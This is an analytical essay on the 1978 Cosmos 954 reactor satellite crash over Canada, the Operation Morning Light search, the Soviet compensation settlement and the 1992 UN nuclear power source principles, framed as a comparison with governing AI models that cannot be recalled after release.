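# Cosmos 954 and the 1992 UN Principles on Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space: does a safety regime written after an accident suit AI systems that cannot be recalled?

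## What is being compared, and what rules existed before 1978?

On 24 January 1978 a Soviet radar satellite, Cosmos 954, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor over northwest Canada. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which works by consensus, drafted eleven non-binding principles in response, and the General Assembly adopted them in December 1992. They cover assessing nuclear-powered spacecraft before launch and warning other states when one is about to fall. The question is whether rules written after an accident can govern AI systems that cannot be recalled, or whether such systems need assessment and warning duties in place before release.

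An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who holds a copy of them can run it. A hosted model runs only on computers its provider controls, so the provider can change or end access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, and its developer cannot reach the copies afterwards. Either kind can work as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Recall means ending the operation of a released system everywhere, including the copies in other hands. Satellites of the 1970s posed a similar problem, because nobody could bring one back for repair, and whether it came down harmlessly depended on equipment installed before launch.

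### Why satellites carried reactors

A nuclear power source is any device that powers a spacecraft from nuclear energy. *Background on Space Nuclear Power* (Aftergood, 1989) describes the two types that have flown. A reactor splits uranium in a controlled chain reaction, and a coolant carries the heat to a converter that makes electricity. A radioisotope generator uses the heat that radioactive material gives off as it decays, without a chain reaction. Every American model uses plutonium-238. In both types the converter is usually a set of thermocouples, pairs of different conductors that produce a voltage when one junction is hotter than the other.

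Radioisotope generators and reactors are dangerous at different times. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 88 years, so a generator is about as radioactive on the launch pad as in orbit. The plutonium emits mainly alpha particles, which penetrate very little, but it is poisonous if inhaled or swallowed. A reactor that has never run contains only weakly radioactive uranium. Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues (2019), in *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise*, a study for the White House science office, conclude that a reactor at launch needs fewer precautions to contain its fuel than a generator does, although engineers must still guard against an accidental chain reaction. After weeks of operation, the reactor's core is full of fission products, many of them intensely radioactive, and the danger is that it will fall back to Earth. The United States has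 flown one reactor, SNAP-10A, in 1965. Controllers started it by radio once it had reached an orbit about 1,300 km up, and it ran for 43 days before a fault elsewhere on the spacecraft shut it down.

The Soviet Union used reactors far more, to power ocean-surveillance satellites that tracked US naval vessels by radar. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar at 950 km would receive an echo nearly 180 times weaker from a ship directly below than the same radar would at 260 km. The satellites therefore flew at between 255 and 270 km, where there is still enough air to slow a spacecraft. Large solar panels would have added drag and shortened the flight, Aftergood explains, and they would have needed batteries for the part of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. A compact reactor avoided both problems.

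A satellite in an orbit that low falls back to Earth unless something raises it. Drag takes energy from the satellite, so it sinks into denser air, where drag increases until the satellite breaks up. At around 950 km, the air is so thin that this takes centuries.

The Soviet safety plan relied on that difference. Bennett (1989), in *A Look at the Soviet Space Nuclear Power Program*, a NASA survey, pieced the design together from open literature and warned that much of the account was speculation because the Soviet Union published so little. By these estimates, the reactor produced about 100 kilowatts of heat and perhaps one or two kilowatts of electricity from a core 24 cm across that held 20 to 31 kg of highly enriched uranium. After two or three months, the satellite was supposed to separate into three parts. Two of them, the rocket stage with the radar antenna along its side and the platform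 that kept the craft steady, would soon fall and burn. The third, the reactor, had its own small rocket engine to raise it to an orbit where it could stay for some 500 years while most of its radioactivity decayed.

This had worked on all fifteen reactor satellites that reached orbit before Cosmos 954. Even so, the safety of people on the ground depended on the parts separating and one engine firing at the end of every mission, after weeks in space.

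### The law in force in January 1978

A falling reactor came under a handful of treaties, which the United Nations (2002) has collected in one volume. The oldest is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article IV bans nuclear weapons from orbit, but the ban does not cover a reactor that powers a radar. Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether governmental or private, and must authorise and supervise the private ones. Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage that its object does to another party to the treaty or to that party's people. Under Article XI, states agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", a phrase that a military power could interpret as it liked.

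Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty came closest to imposing a duty before launch. It required a state to consult others first if it had reason to believe that a planned activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful exploration and use of outer space. At least on a plain reading, this does not cover a reactor core falling on a village, because that does not interfere with anyone's use of outer space. Article V requires states to report immediately anything they discover in space that could endanger the life or health of astronauts, but the treaty contains no matching duty to warn people on the ground.

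The Rescue Agreement of 1968 also imposes notification duties, but they apply only after a space object has fallen, and they bind the state that finds it on its territory. That state must notify the launching state and the Secretary-General. If it has reason to think the object is hazardous, it may tell the launching state, which must then act at once to remove the danger under the finding state's direction.

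Compensation came under the Liability Convention, which COPUOS's legal subcommittee negotiated from 1963 to 1972, according to UNOOSA, the UN's space affairs office. Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. The victim must show that the object caused the damage but not that anyone was careless, although a claim over a collision in space does require proof of fault. The launching state escapes liability only to the extent that the claimant's side was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage. The Convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, and loss of or damage to property, and does not mention the cost of searching for debris or cleaning it up. The claimant state presents its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If a further year of talks fails, either side can call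 for a three-member commission, whose award is binding only if the parties have agreed to be bound.

None of these treaties required a safety assessment, meaning a documented pre-launch analysis of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would cause. The preamble of the Liability Convention mentions "precautionary measures to be taken by States", but its articles do not list any.

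### What American accidents had already changed

A government could still assess its own launches, and the United States did so before its first accident. Idaho National Laboratory's *Atomic Power in Space* (2026), first published by the Department of Energy in 1987, traces the practice to the Navy's navigation satellites. By January 1963 officials had a model charter for a review panel drawn from several agencies, and that year's launches went through an expanded review.

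The safety concept at the time was burn-up, meaning that if a launch failed, the generator was supposed to disintegrate high in the atmosphere and spread its plutonium too thinly to hurt anyone. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both built the generators and regulated nuclear safety, approved the flights despite strong reservations from its licensing staff, who pointed out that the new SNAP-9A generator carried ten times as much plutonium as the previous model.

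On 21 April 1964 the third of these satellites failed to reach orbit, and its SNAP-9A broke up about 50 km above the Earth, as its designers had intended. According to Aftergood, the 17,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) it released tripled the amount of plutonium-238 in the world's environment and added about 4 per cent to the radioactivity from plutonium of all kinds, most of which had come from bomb tests. Later studies in four countries found no measurable health effects, according to an article in *Space Solar Power Review* (1989). The Commission still abandoned burn-up because future generators would carry more plutonium, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Atomic Power in Space II* (2026).

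The new approach took about three years to arrive and owed much to testing as well as to the accident. The next mission was Nimbus B, a weather satellite with 34,000 curies on board. Engineers first packed the plutonium as tiny spheres, meant to scatter on re-entry and be too large to inhale, but tests showed that the spheres broke into pieces small enough to breathe in. They then considered a graphite block that would survive the fall and burst open on the ground. Finally, the Commission settled on a capsule that would stay whole through both re-entry and impact, and gave the contractor six months to develop one.

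In late 1967 Harold Price, the Commission's Director of Regulation, still refused to concur in the launch because the risk of exposing people to radiation appeared greater than in the accidents that reactor designers had to plan for. He did not recommend against it either, reasoning that the regulators could not judge the mission's value. Idaho National Laboratory's history records that the Commission approved the launch in December and the president in January 1968. Safety assessment had forced two redesigns, but the final decision remained with people who had other reasons to launch.

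Nimbus B veered off course after launch on 18 May 1968 because a guidance gyroscope was set wrongly, and the safety officer destroyed the rocket after two minutes. Five months later a salvage team recovered both generators intact from the sea floor off California, about 90 metres down, and the fuel went into a later flight. The *Space Solar Power Review* article counts this as proof that the new re-entry design worked, but it was weaker evidence than that because the generators had never left the atmosphere.

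The Apollo 13 accident in April 1970 tested whether a fuel cask could survive re-entry. The crew used their lunar module as a lifeboat, and it came back to Earth with a plutonium fuel cask meant for the Moon. The pre-launch review had considered this kind of abort. The module broke up, and the cask fell into the Tonga Trench, some 6 km deep, and has not been recovered. Air sampling over the area found no radiation above background, which is good evidence that the cask survived the heat.

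In 1977, the year before Cosmos 954 fell, the Carter administration wrote the review panels into a presidential directive, according to *Overview of the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board Playbook* by Helton, Garman and colleagues. The directive applied only to American launches. The Soviet Union had also had failures by then. Bennett lists a probable loss of a radar satellite at launch in April 1973, a possible one in January 1969, and two payloads that re-entered in the autumn of 1969, at least one of which may have carried a radioactive heat source. The Soviet Union published no information on the power sources it was flying, so other governments had little basis for judging them.

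### When a rule is written and when it acts

Discussions of accidents and regulation often confuse when a rule is written with whether it takes effect before or after harm occurs. A post-accident regime is a set of rules that states adopt in response to an accident. The term refers only to when the rules are written.

The American decision to keep fuel capsules intact followed the 1964 accident, but it applies during design, years before anything can fall. The Liability Convention, by contrast, was in force more than five years before Cosmos 954 came down, and its procedures begin once there is damage to claim for. The 1992 Principles also came after an accident, since COPUOS formally took up the safety of nuclear power sources in 1978, though much of their content concerns the time before harm. UNOOSA's *Nuclear Power Sources* describes a procedure in which states inform the Secretary-General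 of safety assessments they carried out before launch.

Liability rules apply after an accident, but they can also have some effect beforehand, because a state that must pay for any damage has a reason to be careful. How much effect they have depends on whether the state expects a claim and whether money can make good the loss. Liability also leaves other governments without any information until something has fallen on them. To learn of the danger earlier, they need notification, which is a duty to tell other states, an authority or the people affected about a planned release or a loss of control.

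With AI, "waiting for an accident" can mean two things. Legislators may put off writing rules until a serious accident has happened, or they may write rules now that apply only after one has happened. A government could do the first without the second by waiting until after a serious accident to adopt strict duties to assess models before release. Such duties would cover later releases but not weights that people had already downloaded, much as a new launch rule does nothing about a reactor already in orbit.

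## What happened when Cosmos 954 fell on Canada?

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977, two days after a sister satellite that worked alongside it. TASS, the Soviet news agency, told newspaper readers that Cosmos 954 carried scientific equipment for exploring space and that everything on board was working normally. The announcement, which Pietkiewicz (2023) translates in *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice*, did not mention a reactor.

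### Losing control

American intelligence knew that these missions normally ended with the reactor rising to its higher orbit. Analysts also believed that an automatic failsafe would start this manoeuvre if something went wrong, according to the CIA's *Status of Soviet RORSAT* (radar ocean reconnaissance satellite), a note from early December 1977. The reactor on Cosmos 954 did not rise to the higher orbit.

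Pietkiewicz writes that ground controllers lost control of the satellite on 28 October 1977 and that the command to raise the reactor to a higher orbit never reached it. The CIA's summary *Cosmos 954* (March 1978) puts the decisive moment at 6 January 1978, when the satellite began to tumble and lose height faster. TASS later said that the satellite had suddenly lost pressure on the same day. Both dates may be right, since a satellite that no longer obeys commands can still hold steady for a while. After 6 January the CIA's analysts saw no prospect of the Soviets raising the reactor, presumably because nobody can aim the engine of a tumbling spacecraft.

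The cause remains unknown. Leonid Sedov, a Soviet academician, suggested that the satellite had collided with another object. Analysts in the CIA's *Cosmos 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978) suspected that this explanation was meant to save face. They also considered that the satellite might have run out of the gas that kept it pointing the right way. Pietkiewicz thinks the most likely cause was a software fault in the propulsion system.

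### Who warned Canada

According to Time's February 1978 report *Cosmos 954*, Washington made the first diplomatic approach. On 12 January Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, summoned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked what the satellite was carrying, and in particular how highly enriched its uranium was. Brzezinski found the next day's answer "somewhat reassuring" but "not fully satisfactory". On 17 January he asked whether the uranium could explode, and Dobrynin insisted that it could not.

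In some later accounts, Moscow spoke first. According to *Cleaning up Cosmos* (Power and Keeling, 2018), a history drawn from Canadian archives, and Radio Canada International's *Canada History*, the Soviet Union told the United States about the satellite in December 1977. Time's version was written closer to the events and fits better with the CIA's date of 6 January for the failure. If the December date is right, Moscow had a month in which it could have told Canada too.

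Canada learned of the danger from the United States. On 17 January, the CIA's *Status Report on Soviet RORSAT* (1978) forecast re-entry for about the 23rd. Pietkiewicz writes that the United States alerted its NATO allies, Australia, New Zealand and Japan the next day. American specialists saw no need to warn the public because nobody could tell where the satellite would land, and the governments agreed to keep quiet. *The Guardian* later complained that the Americans had taken almost three weeks to tell other governments, though the delay was twelve days counted from 6 January.

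The delay left Canada less time to prepare than the United States. The United States mobilised its Nuclear Emergency Search Team early in January, while Canada activated its own accident team on 20 January, according to Lackenbauer and Dean in *Operation Morning Light*, the published edition of the Canadian military's report. The Canadian team, made up of part-time volunteers from the armed forces, had four days to get ready.

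Soviet and Warsaw Pact troops held exercises in chemical, biological and radiological defence between 16 and 19 January, and CIA analysts thought these might be preparation for the satellite's fall. The CIA also recorded that West German spokesmen at first said both superpowers had told them about the satellite. If so, Moscow was willing to warn a NATO member, so secrecy alone does not explain why it told Canada nothing.

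By the afternoon of 23 January, trackers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, had projected a final track across Australia and the Pacific to the coast of British Columbia. The satellite entered the atmosphere there at 11:53 GMT the next day. A night janitor in Yellowknife saw what looked like a burning jet with dozens of small pieces following it. Carter telephoned Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau 22 minutes after the satellite came down and offered help, which Canada accepted at once. American space scientists told Time that the satellite would have come down near New York City if it had lasted one more orbit.

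### What Moscow told Canada afterwards

The fullest record of the exchanges is Canada's Statement of Claim, reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). On 24 January a Canadian official told the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa that Canada was surprised to have had no notice, and asked urgent questions about the reactor. The ambassador replied that Soviet experts had expected the satellite to come down that day and had thought parts of it might reach the Aleutian Islands. The ambassador added that the reactor was designed to disintegrate completely in the atmosphere, so there should be no sizeable hazard, only insignificant local pollution. Canada turned down the ambassador's offer to send Soviet specialists and asked for answers instead.

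Canada repeated its questions on 27 January and again in writing on 8 February. Searchers needed to know, among other things, what the fuel was made of, what shielding surrounded it and how far the debris might have spread. In its first written reply, on 20 February, the Soviet Union regretted that its specialists had not taken part in the search. A note of 21 March described the reactor in outline. The most useful information came on 31 May, almost six weeks after the first and larger phase of the search ended.

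The ambassador's assurance about burn-up was partly right. Krey, Leifer and colleagues (1979), in *Atmospheric burnup of the cosmos-954 reactor*, sampled the air with balloons up to 39 km and found fine particles of enriched uranium in the high polar stratosphere, in amounts and sizes consistent with a partial burn-up. The rest of the reactor came down in pieces, which Canada collected. The Soviet backup, relying on the reactor to burn up in the atmosphere, was much the same approach that the United States had abandoned for its own generators after the 1964 accident.

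### Operation Morning Light

Debris fell over about 124,000 square kilometres. Power and Keeling, using the military's final report, put the search area at 75,640 square kilometres. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Morning Light* gives a search area larger than the debris field, but the military figure is better evidence for what aircrews covered. It implies that they left more than a third of the affected area unsurveyed.

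The first phase of the search ran until 20 April, when the spring thaw stopped it. Hercules transport planes flew a grid at an average height of about 300 metres, carrying gamma-ray spectrometers to detect radiation from the ground. Helicopters then took teams with hand-held detectors to each suspicious point. Canadian officials were anxious for the operation to look Canadian, so they insisted on loading the American instruments onto Canadian planes, which delayed the start.

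The search equipment worked poorly in the terrain and the cold. The spectrometers worked efficiently only over frozen lakes, because natural minerals set off false alarms over land. Detector batteries drained so fast in the cold that searchers kept them inside their parkas. Ten days into the operation, a helicopter engine froze and stranded 17 people overnight in a blizzard. Members of a private expedition wintering near the Thelon River were the first to report a large piece from the ground, having found it by chance.

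The worst error happened at Lutselk'e, a Dene community on Great Slave Lake. On 30 January a team with insensitive Canadian detectors found no radiation there, and officials declared the settlement clear. Later crews with better instruments removed about 100 radioactive particles, and it proved to be one of the most heavily contaminated settlements in the debris field. Nobody had explained the search to the residents before men in protective suits arrived. In Baker Lake, officials briefed English-speaking children and expected them to tell their Inuktitut-speaking parents. The local languages had no word for radiation, so translators used words like "poison".

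From July to October a private contractor working for the Atomic Energy Control Board, Canada's nuclear regulator, searched mainly in and around the communities. The contractor took more than sixty particles from one backyard in Fort Smith. By mid-October the two phases had recovered more than 4,000 particles, flakes and pieces, most of them no bigger than a grain of pepper.

The danger varied widely from piece to piece. Pietkiewicz gives readings from a few thousandths of a roentgen to 200 roentgens an hour (the roentgen is an old unit of radiation exposure). A few hours of whole-body exposure at the top rate could kill, although radiation from such a small source weakens quickly with distance. One fragment was too radioactive for any container the searchers had, so they left it on the ground until a university could build a suitable one.

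The typical particle was far less dangerous. Officials estimated that swallowing an average one would give a dose similar to that of a bowel X-ray. Lichens readily collect fallout, but Taylor, Hutchison and colleagues (1979), in *Cosmos 954*, found no more radioactivity in lichens near the crash area than old bomb tests had left in the region. Power and Keeling object that the official estimate assumed people would rarely encounter a particle, whereas Dene and Inuit families hunted and gathered food across the whole area and might swallow several. A 2012 investigation of cancers in Fort Resolution could not establish a link with radiation, but the local chief thought the investigators had not taken the satellite seriously enough.

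### How much of the core did they find?

Searchers had expected to find the core in one piece but never did. According to the Health Canada page *Previous nuclear incidents and accidents*, the Atomic Energy Control Board estimated that about 0.1 per cent of the satellite's power source was recovered. Power and Keeling give the same percentage for the satellite's radioactive material, citing Health Canada and a 1982 article about the search. Radio Canada International gives 1 per cent of the fuel, without citing a source.

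Searchers collected about 65 kg of debris, but this weight does not show how much of the reactor core they recovered. It exceeds every published estimate of the uranium in the reactor, so most of the debris must have come from other parts. Pietkiewicz seems to misread the Board's estimate of 0.1 per cent as the share of core material within those 65 kg.

The lower figure is better founded because it comes from the regulator that ran the second phase. It is still an estimate that depends on how much radioactive material the core originally held, which Canada had to work out largely for itself. On either figure, at least 99 per cent of the core is unaccounted for. Some of it was drifting in the stratosphere, and wind had carried fine particles as far as northern Alberta and Saskatchewan. Officials expected whatever remained on the ground to fade into the natural background radiation, which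 is higher there than in most of Canada.

### The claim

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982, *McGill Law Journal*) gives the date as 23 March in the text but 23 January in a footnote. The other sources also give 23 January, which makes more sense because it falls just inside the Liability Convention's normal one-year limit.

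The search had cost Canada C$13.97 million, and it asked for C$6.04 million, or 43 per cent.

| Phase | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 1978 | C$12,048,239 | C$4,414,349 | 37% |
| April to October 1978 | C$1,921,905 | C$1,626,826 | 85% |
| Total | C$13,970,144 | C$6,041,175 | 43% |

Canada claimed only incremental costs, the money it would not have spent if the satellite had stayed up, so it left out the salaries of soldiers already on the payroll. This is why it claimed a much smaller share of the costs for the first phase, which relied on the armed forces, than for the second, which relied on a contractor. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in the *Canadian Yearbook of International Law*, attributes this limit to incremental costs to a strict reading of Article XII of the Convention, under which compensation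 should restore the victim to the position it would have been in without the damage. Canada also left out interest and the cost of the American part of the work, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about three million dollars.

The main legal difficulty was that the Convention does not mention clean-up costs. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. On this argument, the search was a way to repair that damage and prevent more, which a victim has a duty to do. Canada also relied on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and on general international law, under which it claimed that the satellite's entry alone violated its sovereignty.

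Canada also raised the failure to warn in its claim, but only as something that made the damage worse. It complained that Moscow had given no notice of the re-entry and had answered questions late, and it cited no treaty article requiring a warning or prompt answers.

Lawyers disagreed about how strong the case was. In 1978 Peter Haanappel argued that no measurable harm to the environment had appeared and that the Convention's definition of damage did not cover the cost of preventing harm. Schwartz and Berlin replied that he had the facts wrong, because some of the debris could have been lethal, and that courts award damages even when the amount is hard to measure. They found the sovereignty argument much less persuasive. The nearest precedent was an arbitration over fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged cropland in Washington State, and the tribunal there required serious harm.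 Schwartz and Berlin found almost no support for compensating an accidental intrusion that causes none.

Moscow maintained that the search had been largely unnecessary. In a note of 31 May 1978, it said that Soviet specialists considered the radiation generally safe for Canadians, and that in the same situation on Soviet soil the authorities would have ended the search at once. The Soviets had also made clear that they did not want the debris back. Schwartz and Berlin raise the possibility that Moscow suspected Canada of searching partly to gather intelligence about the satellite, but they found no sign that a substantial part of the claimed costs had gone to intelligence gathering.

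### The settlement

The two governments negotiated in February, June and November 1980. On 2 April 1981 they signed a Protocol in Moscow, in which the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. Canada accepted the money as a "full and final" settlement of everything to do with the satellite's break-up. The Protocol, reproduced in UNOOSA's *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981), has three short articles and contains no admission of liability and no reference to the Convention or any other legal basis.

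Canada recovered half of what it had claimed and about a fifth of what it had spent. In its claim, it had reserved the right to ask for more if further damage came to light. The words "full and final" in the settlement appear to end that right, although most of the core was still missing.

One can read this as a success for liability law. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union paid Canada, a NATO member, for an accident with a secret military satellite, and Canada did not have to show that anyone had been careless. Schwartz and Berlin consider the payment an important precedent because no state had previously claimed against another for damage from a falling space object.

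Pietkiewicz argues instead that the parties settled the matter by diplomacy and that the Convention's provisions "are dead", because the Protocol contains no legal basis and the parties never set up a claims commission. This goes too far. The Convention puts talks before any commission, and its drafters had negotiated payment in mind as one possible outcome. Canada also framed its demand in the Convention's terms. But the Protocol does not settle the dispute over whether clean-up costs count as damage, so the next victim would have to argue it again.

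*Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* calls it an oversimplification to infer from the low settlement that the Convention compensates victims badly, because earlier lump-sum settlements, the prospect of longer negotiations and wider politics all influenced the amount. That is a fair point about the Convention's wording, but it also shows that the wording alone could do little for Canada. No award would have been binding without Moscow's consent, so Canada had no certain way of getting more.

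It is also unclear whether the bill made Soviet satellites safer. Pietkiewicz reports that Soviet engineers added a mechanism to push the core out of its vessel so that it would burn up more completely, and that launches resumed in April 1980, a year before the Soviet Union paid. The claim was already pending and may have added to the pressure, but the embarrassment of the crash would have been enough reason to make the change.

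Compensation could not recover the core or give the people of Lutselk'e the warning they never received. At public meetings in May 1978, residents asked why nobody had spoken to them earlier and whether the government would have done more for Toronto. Soon after the crash, Sweden's foreign minister had pointed out that states had no obligation to inform countries that a falling satellite might threaten. In November 1978, two months before Canada presented its claim, the UN authorised COPUOS to set up a working group on nuclear-powered satellites, whose work eventually led to a duty to warn.

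## What do the 1992 Principles require?

After the crash of Cosmos 954, COPUOS drew up the rules that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 14 December 1992, as resolution 47/68, *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space*. They are only recommendations, although the drafters wrote "shall" almost throughout. Bennett (1995), who had advised American delegations at the UN, reports in *A Technical Review of the U.N. Principles* that the United States argued every "shall" ought to be "should". Hoskova (1993), in *The Notification Principle in the 1992 NPS Resolution*, allows that a resolution nobody opposes may express a legal conviction that states share. That is hard to maintain for the Principles, because the United States objected to the mandatory wording, and only it and the Soviet Union had ever flown nuclear power sources.

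*Legal Control of the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (Rossi y Costa, 1998) sorts the Principles' duties into prevention, emergency measures and liability. Prevention takes up the most space. Principles 3 and 4, on design and assessment before launch, make up about half of the text.

### Which spacecraft and which states

The preamble limits the Principles to power sources that generate electricity "for non-propulsive purposes" and that resemble the systems and missions of 1992. This excludes nuclear rocket engines, which heat their propellant directly, and, on a plain reading, reactors whose electricity drives a thruster. The text does not define how far a new design may depart from those of 1992 before the Principles cease to apply, so the state that builds it will decide.

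Benko, Gruber and Schrogl (1993), in *The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, call the exclusion of nuclear engines a set of loopholes. Such engines would probably need far more power than the reactors of 1992, and they could endanger people during launch or when a spacecraft swings past the Earth. Bennett describes the exclusion as a concession to the United States that recognised the text's technical weaknesses. Some of the detailed rules would make no sense for an engine. For example, a ban on starting a reactor before it reaches its operating orbit cannot apply to an engine that has to take the spacecraft there. But the general duties to use nuclear power only where a mission needs it and to assess it first would have suited engines, and Benko and colleagues regret that the drafters did not extend at least those.

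Most of the duties fall on the state that exercises "jurisdiction and control" over the spacecraft at the relevant moment, because only that state can change the design or knows what has gone wrong. That state can change during a mission. In an example from Benko and colleagues, an American shuttle delivers a power source to a space station, and Italy takes over the duties when an Italian astronaut takes sole charge of it. France wanted the duties to fall on the state that owns the launch site, since it gives the final go-ahead. Developing countries that hoped to host launches replied that they could not answer for a device they were not allowed to handle. As a compromise, Principle 4 requires the controlling state to ensure that an assessment takes place, and to cooperate where relevant with the designers, the operator and the host of the launch.

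### How safe the design must be

Principle 3 opens by restricting nuclear power sources to missions that other energy sources cannot operate "in a reasonable way". This would probably not have prevented the launch of Cosmos 954, because Soviet designers could have pointed to the drag of large solar panels at 260 km. A state can also pass this test without showing that the mission is worth its risk. Rossi y Costa reports that in the 1990s Britain proposed requiring states to show this, arguing that people in countries without space programmes run the risk of re-entry and may gain little or nothing from the flight.

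The Principles then limit radiation dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv). With a "high degree of confidence", the design must keep the extra dose to any individual from an accident within 1 mSv a year and confine exposure to a limited region. Natural sources give the average person two or three mSv a year. A dose of 5 mSv is permissible in some years if the person's lifetime average stays within 1 mSv a year. Over a 70-year life, ten years at 5 mSv would use 50 of the 70 mSv allowed. According to *The Acceptability of Reactors in Space* (Buden, 1981), COPUOS's technical working group had recommended a public limit of 5 mSv a year in 1980. It took that figure from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, the scientific body whose advice most countries follow.

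The dose limit does not apply to "low-probability accidents with potentially serious radiological consequences". The design must keep the probability of these accidents "extremely small", but the Principles do not define either phrase with a number. For the worst accidents, then, the Principles restrict only the likelihood of harm.

Bennett objects to any dose limit for accidents, comparing it to a limit on deaths in air crashes. The comparison is only partly fair, because engineers design cars to keep injuries below set levels in a specified crash. Bennett's better point is that the Principles don't define the accidents a design must withstand, whereas regulators of nuclear systems on the ground define these first and then set the safety requirements. The International Atomic Energy Agency also criticised relying only on individual dose limits, and warned that new advice from the radiation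 commission might leave the guidelines out of date from the start.

Benko and colleagues, by contrast, consider the 1 mSv limit so strict that it practically rules out reactors in low orbit, which the Principles formally permit, because nobody can be certain that a reactor will reach its storage orbit. They overlook the exception for unlikely accidents, but the Soviet record gives their view some support. The move to a storage orbit had failed on the sixteenth reactor satellite launched into orbit, and a failure rate of that order is not "extremely small". Without the exception, the dose limit applies, and the most radioactive fragment found in Canada would have delivered 1 mSv in about two seconds to anyone whose whole body was exposed at the highest rate that searchers measured.

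Principle 3 also requires "defence-in-depth", which in a power station means several successive barriers, so that one failure does not release radioactivity. In a spacecraft, an action or procedure must be able to correct or counteract each foreseeable failure. Designers must also make safety systems reliable through redundancy, physical separation and independence. Principle 2 relaxes these requirements by allowing passive design features in place of active systems and by not requiring a backup for every component. This is sensible for a radioisotope generator, which has no moving parts and relies on a strong capsule. Bennett argues that active safety systems might even make a generator less safe, since they can fail too.

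If tumbling prevented the Soviets from raising the reactor, independence is the requirement that Cosmos 954 most plainly failed, because one fault would have disabled both the satellite and the engine that was its main safeguard.

### Rules for reactors

Operators may not start a reactor until it has reached its operating orbit or its path to another planet. Designers must also ensure that it cannot start by accident during a rocket explosion, a re-entry, a crash or a fall into water. Water slows neutrons, which makes a chain reaction in uranium easier to sustain.

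This rule makes a reactor almost harmless when a launch fails, as some will. Buden took past launch records as a guide to the space shuttle and assumed that about 1 per cent of rockets would fail on or near the pad, 1 per cent during early flight, 2 per cent in the second stage and 2 per cent in the last stage before orbit, which gives nearly a 6 per cent chance of losing the payload. By Buden's figures, an unused core of 80 kg of uranium-235 would contain about 0.17 curies of radioactivity, nearly all of it weakly penetrating alpha particles. The same core after a year at full power would contain hundreds of thousands of curies.

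Principle 2 permits one exception, testing on the ground at close to zero power, which creates very few fission products. Bennett points out that without this exception, operators would have to launch an expensive reactor with no assurance that it worked. An untested reactor could also be more dangerous if the spacecraft needed its electricity to move to a safer orbit.

The Principles permit only highly enriched uranium-235 as reactor fuel. Benko and colleagues explain this as a ban on experiments with cheaper and more dangerous fuels. According to a British paper quoted by Bennett, Sholtis and Rashkow (1989) in *United Nations Deliberations on the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Space*, a plutonium reactor would pose a somewhat greater risk. But the wording also excludes low-enriched uranium, which worried American experts. Low-enriched uranium has the advantage that it cannot be made directly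 into a bomb.

The Principles require "a highly reliable operational system" for disposing of any reactor that runs in an orbit too low for permanent storage, but they set no level of reliability and have no specific rule for what should happen if disposal fails. In 1979 COPUOS's technical working group wanted reactors to disperse their radioactive material finely enough to meet international dose advice if disposal failed, and in 1987 Canada proposed that reactors should either come down intact or break up into fine particles. Neither requirement reached the final text, which leaves this case to the dose limits and defence-in-depth.

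### Why 300 years

The Principles allow a reactor to run in a low orbit only if its operator later stores it in a sufficiently high orbit. There, the reactor must stay up long enough for its fission products to decay to "approximately the activity of the actinides", which are the uranium and other heavy elements in the fuel.

A radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life, so if the half-life is T, the fraction left after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T). Many fission products have half-lives of hours or days and soon decay. The ones that last are mainly strontium-90 and caesium-137, with half-lives of about 29 and 30 years. After 300 years, or roughly ten half-lives, about a thousandth of these is left ((1/2)^10 = 1/1,024).

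Buden worked this out for an American design that would have produced 1,200 kilowatts of heat for a year:

| Time after shutdown | Fission products that settle in bone | Of which strontium-90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 894,000 curies | 1,200 curies |
| 24 hours | 505,000 curies | 1,200 curies |
| 300 years | 0.8 curies | 0.8 curies |

Strontium-90 makes up barely a thousandth of the radioactivity at shutdown, but about 0.8 curies of it would remain after 300 years, along with some 0.6 curies of caesium-137. The strontium falls by a factor of 1,500, rather than the 1,024 that ten half-lives of exactly 30 years would give, because its half-life is slightly shorter. The combined 1.4 curies is about eight times the radioactivity of the fresh uranium-235, and would take another three half-lives, or some 90 years, to fall to the same level. The actual wait would be shorter because highly enriched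 uranium also contains a little uranium-234, which is far more radioactive per gram. For a core like this, 300 years is therefore about long enough to meet the definition.

The time depends on how hard and how long the reactor has run. If the same reactor ran for seven years, 4.7 curies of strontium-90 would remain after 300 years, and falling to 0.8 curies would take about 75 more years. This is one reason not to write a fixed number of years into the rule. Benko and colleagues argue similarly against fixing an altitude, because a single height that was safe for every design would rest on so many worst-case assumptions that the cost of reaching it would be hard to justify. Buden equates 300 years with an initial orbit about 740 km up. The Soviet storage orbits, at around 950 km, gave about 500 years, enough to reduce strontium and caesium to about a hundred-thousandth of their original amounts.

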